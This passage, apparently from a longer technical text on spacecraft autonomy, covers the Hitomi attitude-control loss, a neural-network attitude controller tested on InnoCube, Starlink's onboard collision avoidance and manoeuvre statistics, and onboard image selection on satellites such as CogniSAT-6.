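Detection is only half of fault protection, because the response can do damage too. The risk is especially clear in attitude control.

Attitude control runs in a loop. A star tracker photographs the sky and works out the spacecraft's orientation from the pattern of stars. Gyroscopes measure how fast the spacecraft is turning, which allows software to update the orientation between star-tracker readings. Every gyroscope has a bias, a small rotation that it reports even when it is still, so the software must estimate this bias and subtract it. A controller then compares the estimated orientation with the desired one and calculates a torque. In a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, the classical choice, the rule for each axis is roughly:

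torque = −(a × pointing error) − (b × rotation rate)

The first term turns the spacecraft towards the target, and the second slows it down as it arrives. Engineers choose the constants a and b.

Reaction wheels usually supply the torque. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. Sunlight, thin air and magnetism also push on the spacecraft, and the wheels gradually speed up to compensate. Before the wheels reach their limit, magnetorquers have to remove some of their momentum. Magnetorquers are electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Thrusters can do the same job with more force, but they use fuel.

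### The loss of Hitomi

Japan lost its X-ray observatory Hitomi on 26 March 2016 (Japan Standard Time), less than six weeks after launch. An investigation by the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA), published that year, traced the loss to the satellite's control system, which had wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating.

1. Hitomi finished turning towards a new target at 3:22 a.m. The star tracker dropped out while the software was still adjusting its estimate of the gyroscope bias, and the estimate stuck at a wrong value. At about 4:10, the software calculated that the satellite was turning at 21.7 degrees per hour, although it was holding still.
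2. The reaction wheels acted to cancel this rotation and so set the satellite turning for real.
3. The star tracker could have exposed the error. However, the software rejected any star-tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, and at 21.7 degrees per hour a gap of that size opens in less than three minutes. Fault protection also calculated the Sun's direction from the faulty estimate instead of checking it with a Sun sensor, so it found nothing wrong.
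4. With the satellite in the wrong attitude, the magnetorquers could not relieve the wheels properly. Momentum built up until the wheels neared their limit.
5. Fault protection switched to safe mode, which used thrusters to stop the rotation. Engineers had uploaded new thruster settings on 28 February, after the extension of a long telescope boom had changed the satellite's balance. The settings were wrong, and nobody had tested them adequately. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster.
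6. At about 10:37, the satellite began to break up. The solar panels and the boom were among the parts that probably tore off. Controllers failed to make contact that afternoon, and JAXA gave up the recovery effort on 28 April.

Most of these responses are sensible on their own. Wheels should cancel an unwanted rotation, software should reject a star tracker that produces nonsense, and a satellite with overloaded wheels should enter safe mode. The problem was that the controller and the check on it relied on the same estimate. An independent comparison with a Sun sensor, which requires no machine learning, could have revealed a discrepancy of about 20 degrees within an hour, more than five hours before the breakup.

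The wrong thruster settings were a separate error, and Hitomi might have survived the first error without them. The settings had gone unused for almost a month because safe mode runs only in an emergency. A fatal mistake in safe mode, a spacecraft's last protection, can therefore go unnoticed during daily operations.

### A neural network controls InnoCube

Hitomi's software used conventional rules that engineers had written and tuned. In the LeLaR project, the University of Würzburg replaced this kind of controller with a neural network on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite built with the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as the first successful in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller. An earlier project had prepared a similar experiment for ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, but AI had full control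 only in simulation and ground tests.

The network learned entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. Once per simulated second, it received 39 numbers describing the satellite's current and previous states, including pointing error, rotation rate and wheel speeds, together with its own last command. It then set a torque for each of the three wheels, and a formula scored the result. The formula gave the most points for holding the satellite within about 1 degree of its target and fewer for moving closer to it, and deducted points for overshooting or turning away. Training adjusted the network to raise its scores.

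A network trained on one exact simulation may fail on a real satellite that differs slightly from it, so the team varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis and added sensor noise based on tests in a vacuum chamber. After launch, the operators tightened the safety limits, and the team trained the network further for a billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight. The finished network takes up 105 kilobytes and makes each decision in 38 milliseconds on InnoCube's 40 MHz processor, fast enough for a loop that runs once a second.

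Djebko and colleagues report these manoeuvres:

| Date in 2025 | Manoeuvres | Time to settle within 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | One, with the network as it was before the extra training | 114 s |
| 8 December | One, during which a wheel stopped responding for several seconds | 132 s |
| 13 December | One, with wheels that started late | 58 s |
| 15 December | Six, from different starting attitudes | 52 to 124 s |
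| 17 December | Seven, of which six were the same 120° turn | 44 to 96 s |

The wheels performed worse than in simulation. Some took up to 20 seconds to start, and speed readings sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The network still turned the satellite to its target each time, without retraining on flight data. It was slower than in simulation, where the 120-degree turns took 36 to 38 seconds. In the two longer December series, the largest error after settling was 0.91 degrees.

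The team measured that accuracy with gyroscopes alone, because InnoCube has no star tracker, and gave the software an assumed orientation at the start of each manoeuvre. The results therefore show how well the network followed the gyroscopes, not where the satellite actually pointed. A remaining gyroscope bias of 0.01 degrees per second would make the satellite drift by 0.6 degrees a minute without the error showing in the results. The satellite also counted as settled only if it stayed within 1 degree of its target for at least 15 seconds, so errors just after settling were bound to be small.

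InnoCube's ordinary PD controller flew the same two series of manoeuvres and settled within 1 degree in three of the seven and two of the six. This does not prove that neural networks control satellites better, because engineers had tuned the PD controller by hand for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees, while the network had trained specifically for 1 degree. A fairer comparison would use a PD controller tuned for 1 degree. The network also gave the wheels more abrupt commands.

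A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored the network throughout each test, which could last at most 15 minutes. It limited wheel speed and torque, and it would have shut the network off if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis. On two axes, a wheel at its limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute can turn a satellite that starts at rest at only about 12 degrees per second. On the third axis, around which InnoCube turns more easily, a wheel at its limit of 700 could produce about 24 degrees per second, so the rotation check was needed in addition to the wheel-speed limits.

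If a limit had been broken, the Safety Cage would have switched off the network and left the satellite idle, with no commands to the wheels or magnetorquers. Hitomi's safe mode had to fire thrusters correctly to save the satellite. InnoCube can safely do nothing because it has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. A larger satellite with panels that must face the Sun would need a working backup controller. The Safety Cage never had to intervene in the tests, so they provide no flight evidence of how well the shutdown works.

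All these manoeuvres were short, and the magnetorquers only compensated for the satellite's own magnetism. Djebko and colleagues want the network to control the magnetorquers next, so that it can also keep the wheels from building up too much momentum. Such manoeuvres take more than half an hour each, over twice the time limit for the 2025 tests. The team also plans to try the method on other satellites.

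## Avoiding collisions in orbit

A satellite that turns the wrong way usually harms only itself, but one that changes its orbit can end up in the path of another operator's satellite. A spacecraft therefore cannot avoid collisions safely using only its own measurements. Objects in low Earth orbit travel at nearly 8 km per second, and two on crossing orbits can meet at more than 10 km per second. At that speed, even a small fragment can destroy a satellite.

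### From tracking to a new trajectory

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Operators deal with one in seven steps:

1. Tracking. Radars, telescopes and the satellites' own navigation receivers measure where objects are. Software turns the measurements into predicted trajectories and estimates how uncertain they are.
2. Screening. A computer compares the trajectories and picks out pairs that will pass close together. The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron, the main provider, does this every eight hours.
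3. Warning message. The operator receives both objects' predicted positions, velocities and uncertainties at closest approach. The squadron produced about 600,000 such messages a day in 2023, three times as many as in 2020, according to DLR's *Collision avoidance*, a page by the German Aerospace Center.
4. Risk estimate. The operator calculates the probability of collision, the chance that the two objects will hit given the uncertainty of their positions.
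5. Decision. The operator compares the probability with a threshold and considers fuel, timing and whether the other satellite might move.
6. Manoeuvre. The satellite fires a thruster, usually well in advance. A speed change of 1 cm per second along the direction of travel shifts it by about 1.3 km after 12 hours, but by only about 540 m after five.
7. Sharing. The operator publishes the new trajectory so that others can screen against it.

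Computers already do most of this work, but people at many operators still make the decision. At ESA, a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 typically prompts several teams to prepare a manoeuvre, according to *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026). If the other object is an active satellite, the two operators usually agree by phone or email which one will move. NASA notes that planning a manoeuvre can then take several days.

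### What Starlink satellites do on board

The satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation of more than 11,000, make the decision on board. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and a software supplier, describes the system, including the division of work set out below.

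| Step | On the ground | On the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Sensors track other objects | The satellite measures its own position |
| Screening | The squadron compares trajectories | Software rechecks the planned path against the warnings it holds |
| Warning message | SpaceX receives and uploads it | Software stores it |
| Risk estimate | | Software calculates it |
| Decision | People set the rules beforehand | Software applies them |
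| Manoeuvre | | Software plans and performs it |
| Sharing | SpaceX computes and publishes the predicted trajectory | The satellite sends down its plan |

A satellite that had to wait eight hours for each screening could not replan quickly. SpaceX solved this by requesting warnings about every object within a large volume around each planned path. The satellite can then check a new path against these nearby objects by itself.

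About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours. If the satellite is going to drift out of its assigned slot, the software plans a correction and checks the result against the map. If the risk is too high, it alters the path and checks again until the risk is acceptable. Only the collision-avoidance software can change the plan for the next 12 hours; routine corrections cannot. For satellites climbing to their orbits or descending from them, this period is three hours.

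SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in a passage that the fan site Tesmanian reproduced, that its satellites plan their manoeuvres without human input but that people still have an oversight role.

Hejduk and colleagues consider "autonomous" a misleading word for this arrangement, because with a constant, instant link it would make no difference whether the computer was in orbit or on the ground. They think such satellites differ from others in that they may move before their operator can tell anyone else.

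### Calculating the probability of collision

When two objects are small compared with the uncertainty of their positions and pass each other quickly, this approximation gives the probability of collision:

Pc ≈ R² / (2 σx σy) × exp[−½ (x²/σx² + y²/σy²)]

It applies to the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion at closest approach.

- Pc is the probability of collision.
- R is the combined radius, meaning the radii of the two objects added together.
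- x and y are the predicted miss distances along the two axes of the plane.
- σx and σy are the standard deviations of the objects' relative position along those axes. They combine the uncertainties of both trajectories.
- exp[…] is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

The formula multiplies the area of the target, πR², by the probability density at its centre. It assumes that the errors along the two axes are independent and follow bell curves.

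Take a combined radius of 10 m, a predicted miss of 300 m along one axis and none along the other, and a standard deviation of 100 m on both:

Pc ≈ 10² / (2 × 100 × 100) × exp[−½ × (300/100)²] = 0.005 × 0.0111 = 0.000056

The probability of collision is about 6 in 100,000. An operator using the common threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not move its satellite, but a Starlink satellite would move because the probability is 185 times SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million.

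Now suppose better tracking halves the standard deviation to 50 m and the predicted miss stays the same:

Pc ≈ 10² / (2 × 50 × 50) × exp[−½ × (300/50)²] = 0.02 × 0.000000015 = 0.0000000003

The probability of a collision drops to about 3 in 10 billion, and no spacecraft needs to move. If better tracking had shown a miss distance of 50 m instead of 300 m, the probability would have risen to about 1.2%, which is a real danger.

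Worse tracking has a less obvious effect, shown here for the same 300 m miss:

| Standard deviation on both axes | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 3 in 10 billion |
| 100 m | 6 in 100,000 |
| 212 m | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 km | 5 in 100,000 |
| 10 km | 5 in 10 million |

The probability peaks at a standard deviation of 212 m and then falls, because the object could be in so many places that it is unlikely to be where the satellite is. A low probability can therefore mean either that the objects will miss or that their positions are poorly known. At a standard deviation of 10 km, an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not move its satellite, but a Starlink satellite would still move.

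This caution leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres. Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and using up fuel, because nobody can accurately predict how the thin upper atmosphere will slow them down (*Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, 2026).

In the formula, halving R cuts the probability to a quarter, so a satellite can lower its risk by turning its narrow side towards the approaching object. Starlink satellites do this when they have no margin left to move, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX chiede agli operatori di condividere i dati dei satelliti*, which reports on an October 2026 talk by Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink.

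### Starlink's manoeuvre record

SpaceX reports its manoeuvres to the FCC twice a year. Its filing of 1 July 2026 (SpaceX, 2026) counts 65,137 manoeuvres by first-generation satellites and 142,015 by second-generation ones between December 2025 and May 2026. The total of 207,152 averages about 1,140 a day, or one every 76 seconds. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* gives the figures for the first two periods below, and Bela's *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink* gives the third.

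| Period | Manoeuvres | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 | 277 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 | 793 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 | 813 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 | 1,138 |

The count nearly tripled between the first two periods without a matching rise in traffic. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered its threshold at the time. In 2022, the company had given a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

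According to the formula, with a combined radius of 10 m and a standard deviation of 100 m, a satellite with the 2022 threshold moves if the predicted miss distance is less than 353 m. With a threshold of 3 in 10 million, it moves if the distance is less than 441 m. If objects pass at random positions, the number of manoeuvres is proportional to the area of a circle with this distance as its radius, so it rises by 56%. With a standard deviation of 1 km, the limit rises from 1.8 to 3.2 km and the number of manoeuvres more than triples. A lower threshold therefore adds the most manoeuvres for poorly tracked objects.

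Traffic has grown as well. Pultarova reports that Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, while the total number of working spacecraft rose from around 10,000 to about 16,000. Other operators' satellites therefore increased from roughly 4,000 to 6,000, and the number of possible pairs between Starlink satellites and the others rose from 24 million to 60 million, a factor of 2.5. Starlink's manoeuvres quadrupled between the first and last periods in the table. On this rough estimate, which ignores debris and differences in altitude, traffic growth explains a good part of the increase in manoeuvres, but not all.

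The causes of the latest rise, of 39%, are harder to separate. SpaceX says it also uses criteria based on miss distance, but it does not state them or say whether it changed any criterion during the half-year. It has moved its working satellites below 500 km, where they meet different objects. The manoeuvres caused by a single satellite offer a partial check, because growth in the number of objects to avoid cannot explain a rise in them. Bela reports that Honghu-2, a Chinese experimental satellite, caused 1,143 Starlink manoeuvres from June to November 2025. In the next half-year it caused 1,740, or 52% more. More Starlink satellites near its path, a change in its orbit or stricter criteria could each have contributed.

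A few objects cause a disproportionate share of avoidance manoeuvres. The ten at the top of SpaceX's list, all satellites rather than debris, account for 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total. Outside special agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

SpaceX also lists 22 conjunctions in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended:

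| Cause given by SpaceX | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar predictions, mostly of objects without propulsion | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened properly | 5 |
| Outage of Space-Track.org, the US military's data-sharing website | 3 |
| Manoeuvring satellites with inaccurate or missing trajectory data | 2 |

That is about one failure for every 9,400 manoeuvres. SpaceX attributes every failure to the data the satellites received rather than to their onboard decisions. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this account. The list also cannot include close approaches that no sensor or operator reported.

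Even successful manoeuvres leave some risk. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each one reduces the probability of collision to about one in a million, and that Starlink may have made a million manoeuvres by June 2027. Together, those risks would give a 63% chance of at least one collision. That estimate looks high, because one in a million is more than three times SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million and should trigger another manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre reduced the risk to that threshold, the chance would be 26%. It may be lower if most manoeuvres take the satellite well clear, but neither figure includes the risk from satellites that change course without warning.

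### The close approaches of 2019, 2021 and 2025

In 2019, ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid a Starlink satellite. SpaceX had disabled its automatic avoidance system on the Starlink satellite. The Space Review reported at the time that SpaceX used the system only on satellites in their operational orbits. The outcome therefore depended on people at the two organisations. The incident is evidence about the limits of manual coordination, but it can't be used to judge the software's decisions.

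China moved its crewed space station twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites. *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*, in Astronomy, reports that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell found that in one case the Starlink satellite appeared to have changed course too. It was unclear whether SpaceX would have told China about that manoeuvre. SpaceX said afterwards that its satellites always take responsibility for moving when they meet another operator's craft. This promise prevents collisions only if the other operator knows about it, trusts it and keeps its craft on the published path.

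The December 2025 approach had a different cause. The Chinese company CAS Space launched nine satellites from Jiuquan on 10 December. Nicolls wrote that one of them passed 200 m from STARLINK-6079 at an altitude of 560 km, and that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites. CAS Space replied that it always chooses launch times that avoid known satellites and debris, according to IBTimes UK's *Starlink Executive Says China's Satellite Launch Lacked 'Coordination,' Risking Everyone in Space*. It also said the approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, The Independent's *Starlink and Chinese satellites narrowly miss each other* reports.

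Both companies could be right. Screening before a launch covers only roughly the first few hours of flight, and the US military may take from a day to several weeks to catalogue the new satellites and start screening them regularly. Until then, other operators depend on whatever trajectories the new satellites' owners provide. SpaceX reduces the risk of collision for its own launches by releasing satellites at around 300 km, where there is little traffic, and uploading their trajectories within hours.

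SpaceX attributes three of its 22 failures to the CAS Space launch but does not name the Starlink satellites involved. Two more came from launches of the Electron rocket, built by the American company Rocket Lab, so the problem is not limited to Chinese launches.

### When both satellites move

Automation on both satellites creates a new danger because their manoeuvres can cancel out. Suppose two satellites are on course for the same point, and each plans to climb 300 m, assuming the other will hold its course. With a combined radius of 10 m and a standard deviation of 50 m in their relative position, each calculates a collision risk of 3 in 10 billion after the climb. But if both climb, they are again on course for the same point, 300 m higher, and the actual risk is 2%.

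The usual exchange of trajectories may be too slow to prevent this. In 2023, a Starlink satellite in its working orbit typically moved within about five hours of settling on a plan, but the squadron screened only every eight hours. Hejduk and colleagues compare the danger to the 2009 collision of the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose because Cosmos 2251 had stopped working years earlier and could not have manoeuvred.

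One remedy is to agree in advance which operator moves. Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres, and NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to its plan. This works well, but it would fail between two constellations that both replan at short notice, because the satellite that was not supposed to dodge might still make a routine correction at the wrong moment.

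When other operators' satellites pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX now often divides responsibility for avoiding collisions by time. The other operator acts first, well before the close approach. If the risk remains nearer the time, the Starlink satellite maneuvers. The operators don't have to talk each time, and if one fails to act, the other still has a chance to.

NASA and SpaceX designed a more general scheme for Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that plan their own manoeuvres close to Starlink's orbits. An operator submits a planned trajectory to a central computer, which screens it in under a minute. If the computer finds a dangerous conjunction, both operators see it on a shared list, where each can claim responsibility for moving, refuse it or leave the entry blank. Once one claims it, the other should stay on course.

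The designers first wanted the computer to reject any trajectory that created a conjunction. They dropped this because it would have penalised whoever updated last, and so discouraged the frequent updates that safety requires. A central authority that decided who had to move would have needed confidential details from every operator, and it could not have forced anyone to obey. Under the voluntary scheme, licensing agencies can at least inspect the record afterwards. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge that an operator able to react late can still wait until the other has to move.

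In the Starling 1.5 flight test, a NASA satellite used a screening service built by SpaceX to accept responsibility for resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre itself. The manoeuvre succeeded, so the scheme works in orbit between two willing partners. However, the test plan set the threshold for action artificially low and left serious close approaches to people, so the result is little evidence of how two automated fleets would handle a real emergency.

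### Whether a probability is permission to manoeuvre

Oktenli argues that software should not move a satellite just because the estimated probability of a collision crosses a threshold. The probability depends on the age of the tracking data, the assumed size of the objects and the model of the errors. Two close approaches with the same probability may call for different responses if one involves a crewed station, a satellite that can move itself or a trajectory that is out of date. A manoeuvre also uses fuel, interrupts service and makes other operators' forecasts wrong until they receive the new path. If thousands of satellites react to fixed thresholds, one manoeuvre may lead to another.

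Oktenli proposes keeping the evidence, the choice among options and the authority to act separate. The software would have less authority when data are old, models give conflicting results or operators cannot reach each other, even if little time is left.

In *Stargaze*, a description of its tracking system of the same name, SpaceX argues against waiting for human approval. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was expected to pass about 9,000 m from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, reducing the expected distance to about 60 m. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour of detection the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre. SpaceX says the manoeuvre might not have succeeded if it had required human approval.

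The incident is better evidence for faster tracking than for removing people from the decision. Screening every eight hours could have given the warning too late, but a prompt warning left hours for a person to approve the manoeuvre. The volume of work is a stronger argument for automation. At ten minutes each, 1,140 approvals a day would take 190 hours, which would require about 24 people working eight-hour shifts. SpaceX could pay them, but people who approve a stream of tiny risks are likely to stop examining each one.

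Oktenli accepts that requiring a person to approve every small correction could be dangerous, and would let operators authorise low-risk, reversible adjustments beforehand. How software should act on poor information is still disputed. In the late-2025 case, the other operator was not sharing its satellite's trajectory, and the satellite might have moved again. By Oktenli's criteria, the Starlink satellite should have had less authority just when it needed to act. The proposal would let it act only if the operator had already approved a safe response to unreliable data, such as a small move into an empty part of the orbit. Starlink's low threshold is a cruder version of the same idea, since it makes satellites move even when the tracking is poor.

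### Sharing trajectories

No treaty or global rule requires operators to publish their trajectories or announce manoeuvres. *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* (2026) reports that Starlink satellites had conjunctions with about 650 manoeuvring satellites of other operators in 2026, and that operators shared data for only about half of these. In six months, SpaceX counted some 164,000 conjunctions within four hours after another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Many were harmless, but an operator can't tell which ones without fresh data.

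Three systems for exchanging trajectories matter most to Starlink and its neighbours:

| System | Run by | Screening | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-Track.org | US military | Every eight hours | In service |
| Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) | US Department of Commerce | Regular and on demand | Pilot |
| Space Safety platform | SpaceX | Warnings within a minute of an upload | Open to all operators, free of charge |

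TraCSS is the US government's civilian traffic coordination service for satellite operators. By August 2026 it had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites, according to Oktenli. Starlink must account for a large share of these, because all other operators together have only about 6,000 working satellites. Jewett (2026) reports in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that uncertain funding has kept the system in the pilot stage.

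SpaceX has moved faster, opening its Stargaze screening to other operators on 25 August 2026, as SatNews reported in *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*. Stargaze uses the nearly 30,000 star trackers on Starlink satellites to make about 30 million observations a day of other objects crossing their view. Ground sensors may observe a given object only a few times a day. By Nicolls's estimate, Stargaze tracks about 90% of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*.

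Stargaze is less useful against debris because it can track only objects of about half a metre or more, whereas military sensors can follow pieces of about 10 cm. SpaceX has therefore traded Stargaze data for part of the US military's most accurate catalogue. UA.News' *US military granted SpaceX access to sensitive data*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes concern that the trade gives SpaceX an advantage over rival tracking services and makes the government too dependent on the company. The Space Force says the military data are for SpaceX's internal use only. According to The Insider's *Пентагон предоставил SpaceX эксклюзивный доступ к секретным данным отслеживания космических объектов*, industry and government sources are unsure whether SpaceX may use them to improve what it supplies to other operators.

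Faster screening cannot make up for operators who don't share their satellites' trajectories. According to Nicolls's figures, most of the missing trajectories belong to Chinese and Russian satellites, though some American, European and Japanese operators also withhold theirs. Amazon, which is building a rival constellation, says it coordinates every launch with SpaceX and has no difficulty sharing its data. In October 2025, China and NASA worked together for the first time to avoid a collision, although Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, notes that neither side disclosed more than it had to.

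## Choosing what to observe

An imaging satellite can take more pictures than its radio link can carry, and a rover often stands for hours among rocks that nobody on Earth has seen yet. Onboard software can choose which pictures to send or which rocks to examine. A poor choice wastes an observation but seldom endangers the spacecraft, so this is one of the easier decisions to hand over. It has up to five steps:

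1. Take a first look, often with a wide or coarse image.
2. Classify what the image shows, such as cloud or clear ground, rock or soil.
3. Rank the possible targets by criteria that scientists set beforehand.
4. Point the instrument at the best target.
5. Decide which data to send home, and in what order.

In dynamic targeting, the spacecraft analyses a first image and then points an instrument at what the analysis found. A simple cloud filter involves no pointing and only checks images the satellite has already taken. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, note that rejecting bad images afterwards saves storage and transmission, while looking ahead also saves the time and energy of a useless observation. The filter has the advantage that a rejected image can stay in memory until someone asks for it, which is impossible if the satellite never took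 the image.

### From Earth Observing-1 to present satellites

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, launched in November 2000, was among the first to classify its own images. Its software used a support vector machine to pick out scientifically interesting scenes. It also used spectral unmixing, which estimates the materials in a pixel from its colours. This took hours on board, according to NASA JPL, whereas a neural network on a present-day AI chip can analyse an image in tens of seconds or less. The comparison is loose because the two calculations differ. Results that take hours can guide observations on a later orbit, but they arrive too late for the current pass.

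Φ-sat-1, an ESA CubeSat launched in September 2020, detected clouds with a convolutional neural network, which recognises patterns in small patches of an image. The network ran on a commercial vision chip and let the satellite send mainly useful pictures. Φ-sat-2 followed in August 2024 with the same type of chip. CogniSAT-6, launched in March 2024, can also monitor water, classify land use and detect ships. Planet Labs' Pelican-2, launched in January 2025, carries a more powerful NVIDIA computer to analyse its images in orbit. Lupu and colleagues found it unclear whether the satellite also trains networks in orbit.

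### What a cloud filter gains and loses

Clouds block the view of optical satellites up to two-thirds of the time, according to NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). Suppose a satellite takes 300 images, 100 of them clear, and can send only 100 to Earth. If it chooses at random, about 33 of those it sends will be clear.

Now add a filter that passes 95% of clear images and 10% of cloudy ones:

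| | Clear | Cloudy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images taken | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Images the filter passes | 95 | 20 | 115 |
| Images sent, chosen at random from those | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The filter raises the number of clear images sent to the ground from 33 to 83. Of the 17 clear images not sent, the filter wrongly rejected five, and the other 12 did not fit on the link. The satellite could send some of those 12 by starting with the images the filter rates most likely to be clear.

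The benefit depends on how many images the link can carry. If it could carry 200, random choice would return 67 clear images and the filter would return 95. If it could carry all 300, the filter's only effect would be to hold back five clear images.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 clear images show wildfire smoke, which the filter mistakes for cloud. It then passes only 10% of the smoke images, the same share as for cloudy images.

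| Method | Smoke images sent, out of 10 | All clear images sent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 | 33 |
| Filter that treats smoke scenes as clear | 8.3 | 83 |
| Filter that mistakes smoke for cloud | 0.9 | 81 |

The faulty filter hardly changes the overall result, so an operator who tracks only the number of clear images would see nothing wrong. But for anyone studying fires, it is worse than no filter. Smoke is easy to mistake for cloud in visible light. A Landsat picture that NASA JPL published with its announcement shows grey ash and smoke from Indonesia's Mount Raung drifting among scattered white clouds.

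### Dynamic targeting on CogniSAT-6

JPL tested dynamic targeting on CogniSAT-6 between July and September 2025. Open Cosmos built and operates this briefcase-sized satellite, and Ubotica supplied its AI payload. The satellite has only one camera, so it tilts the camera forward to photograph what lies ahead, then tilts it back while the software analyses the picture.

Chien and colleagues give the time available at an altitude of 500 km. The distances here follow from the geometry:

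| Forward tilt | Distance ahead on the ground | Time until the satellite is overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | about 430 km | 60 s |
| 45° | about 520 km | 74 s |
| 50° | about 635 km | 90 s |

NASA JPL rounds the look-ahead distance to 500 km. The spacecraft covers that distance in little more than a minute, which is too short for a ground team to take part, even with a perfect link.

To avoid clouds, the satellite uses a neural network to mark the cloudy pixels in the look-ahead image. The software then averages them along the direction of flight, which gives one cloud value for each strip of ground from left to right. For example, six strips might have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the camera can cover three neighbouring strips, the four possible views have totals of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so the software chooses the third. It looks up the sideways tilt for that view in a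 table computed on the ground. If the whole scene is cloudy, the satellite can cancel the picture.

The table has to account for the Earth's rotation. At the equator, the ground moves up to 42 km sideways in 90 seconds, so a satellite that ignored this could aim at the wrong place. The camera records its colour bands one after another, and at the steep viewing angle of 50 degrees they no longer lined up. The team switched to a classifier that needs only one broad band and began testing a correction for the others. It also had to read less data from the camera, which was not designed for such a quick response.

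By 29 August 2025, the team had flown eight tests. NASA JPL described cloud avoidance as proven. The flights show that a small satellite can look, decide and point in the time available. However, neither the announcement nor the flight report compares the share of clear images with and without the look-ahead, so the size of the benefit in orbit is unknown. Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already used a look-ahead camera to steer its greenhouse-gas instrument away from clouds, so the idea was less new than the announcement's "for the first time" may suggest. CogniSAT-6 mainly added analysis by onboard AI.

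More elaborate AI can be too slow for choosing what to observe. In *SAT-Edge-Agent*, He and Xu (2026) used a small computer on the ground to test a language model that calls an object detector and describes the result. Each image took 29 seconds on average, and the detector needed less than one of them. Before the CogniSAT-6 flights, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues had allowed 40 seconds for analyzing an image and turning the satellite combined (*Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*). The language model would use most of that time for little gain, because a satellite can point its camera without a written description.

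The next planned tests were searches for storms, wildfires and volcanic eruptions. CogniSAT-6 is poorly equipped to detect heat because its camera records wavelengths only up to 884 nanometres, in the near infrared. Without data from longer wavelengths, NASA JPL warns, software can confuse hot spots with the "red edge", the sharp rise in how much light healthy plants reflect just beyond visible red.

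A larger project, Federated Autonomous Measurement (FAME), is to let satellites from different operators alert one another. A satellite that detects a fire could signal another following behind it to take a closer look. NASA ESTO's *FAME* says that dynamic targeting lets a spacecraft adjust its trajectory, but CogniSAT-6 only turned, without changing its orbit.

NASA JPL planned to have the software on seven spacecraft by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027, and hoped for 60 by summer 2028. The companies gave slightly different dates. Ubotica expected to begin with six spacecraft in summer 2026, and Loft Orbital announced flights from June 2026 in *Loft Selected by NASA JPL to Deploy AI Software*. Open Cosmos (2026) said in April that two of its working satellites would join. These sources describe plans and contain no results from the joint flights.

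### A network trained in orbit

CogniSAT-6 used networks trained on the ground, but Lupu and colleagues, from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and The Aerospace Corporation, finished training their network on a CubeSat. The satellite's thermal camera records heat instead of reflected light, so it works day and night. The network's task was to mark the pixels that show the Moon.

The team first trained the network on the ground to imitate a larger, general-purpose vision model, using about 14 million images. The team then selected 40 thermal pictures of the Moon that the satellite had sent down, marked the Moon in each and uploaded the labels. On 8 August 2025, the satellite trained the network with them for about 13 minutes.

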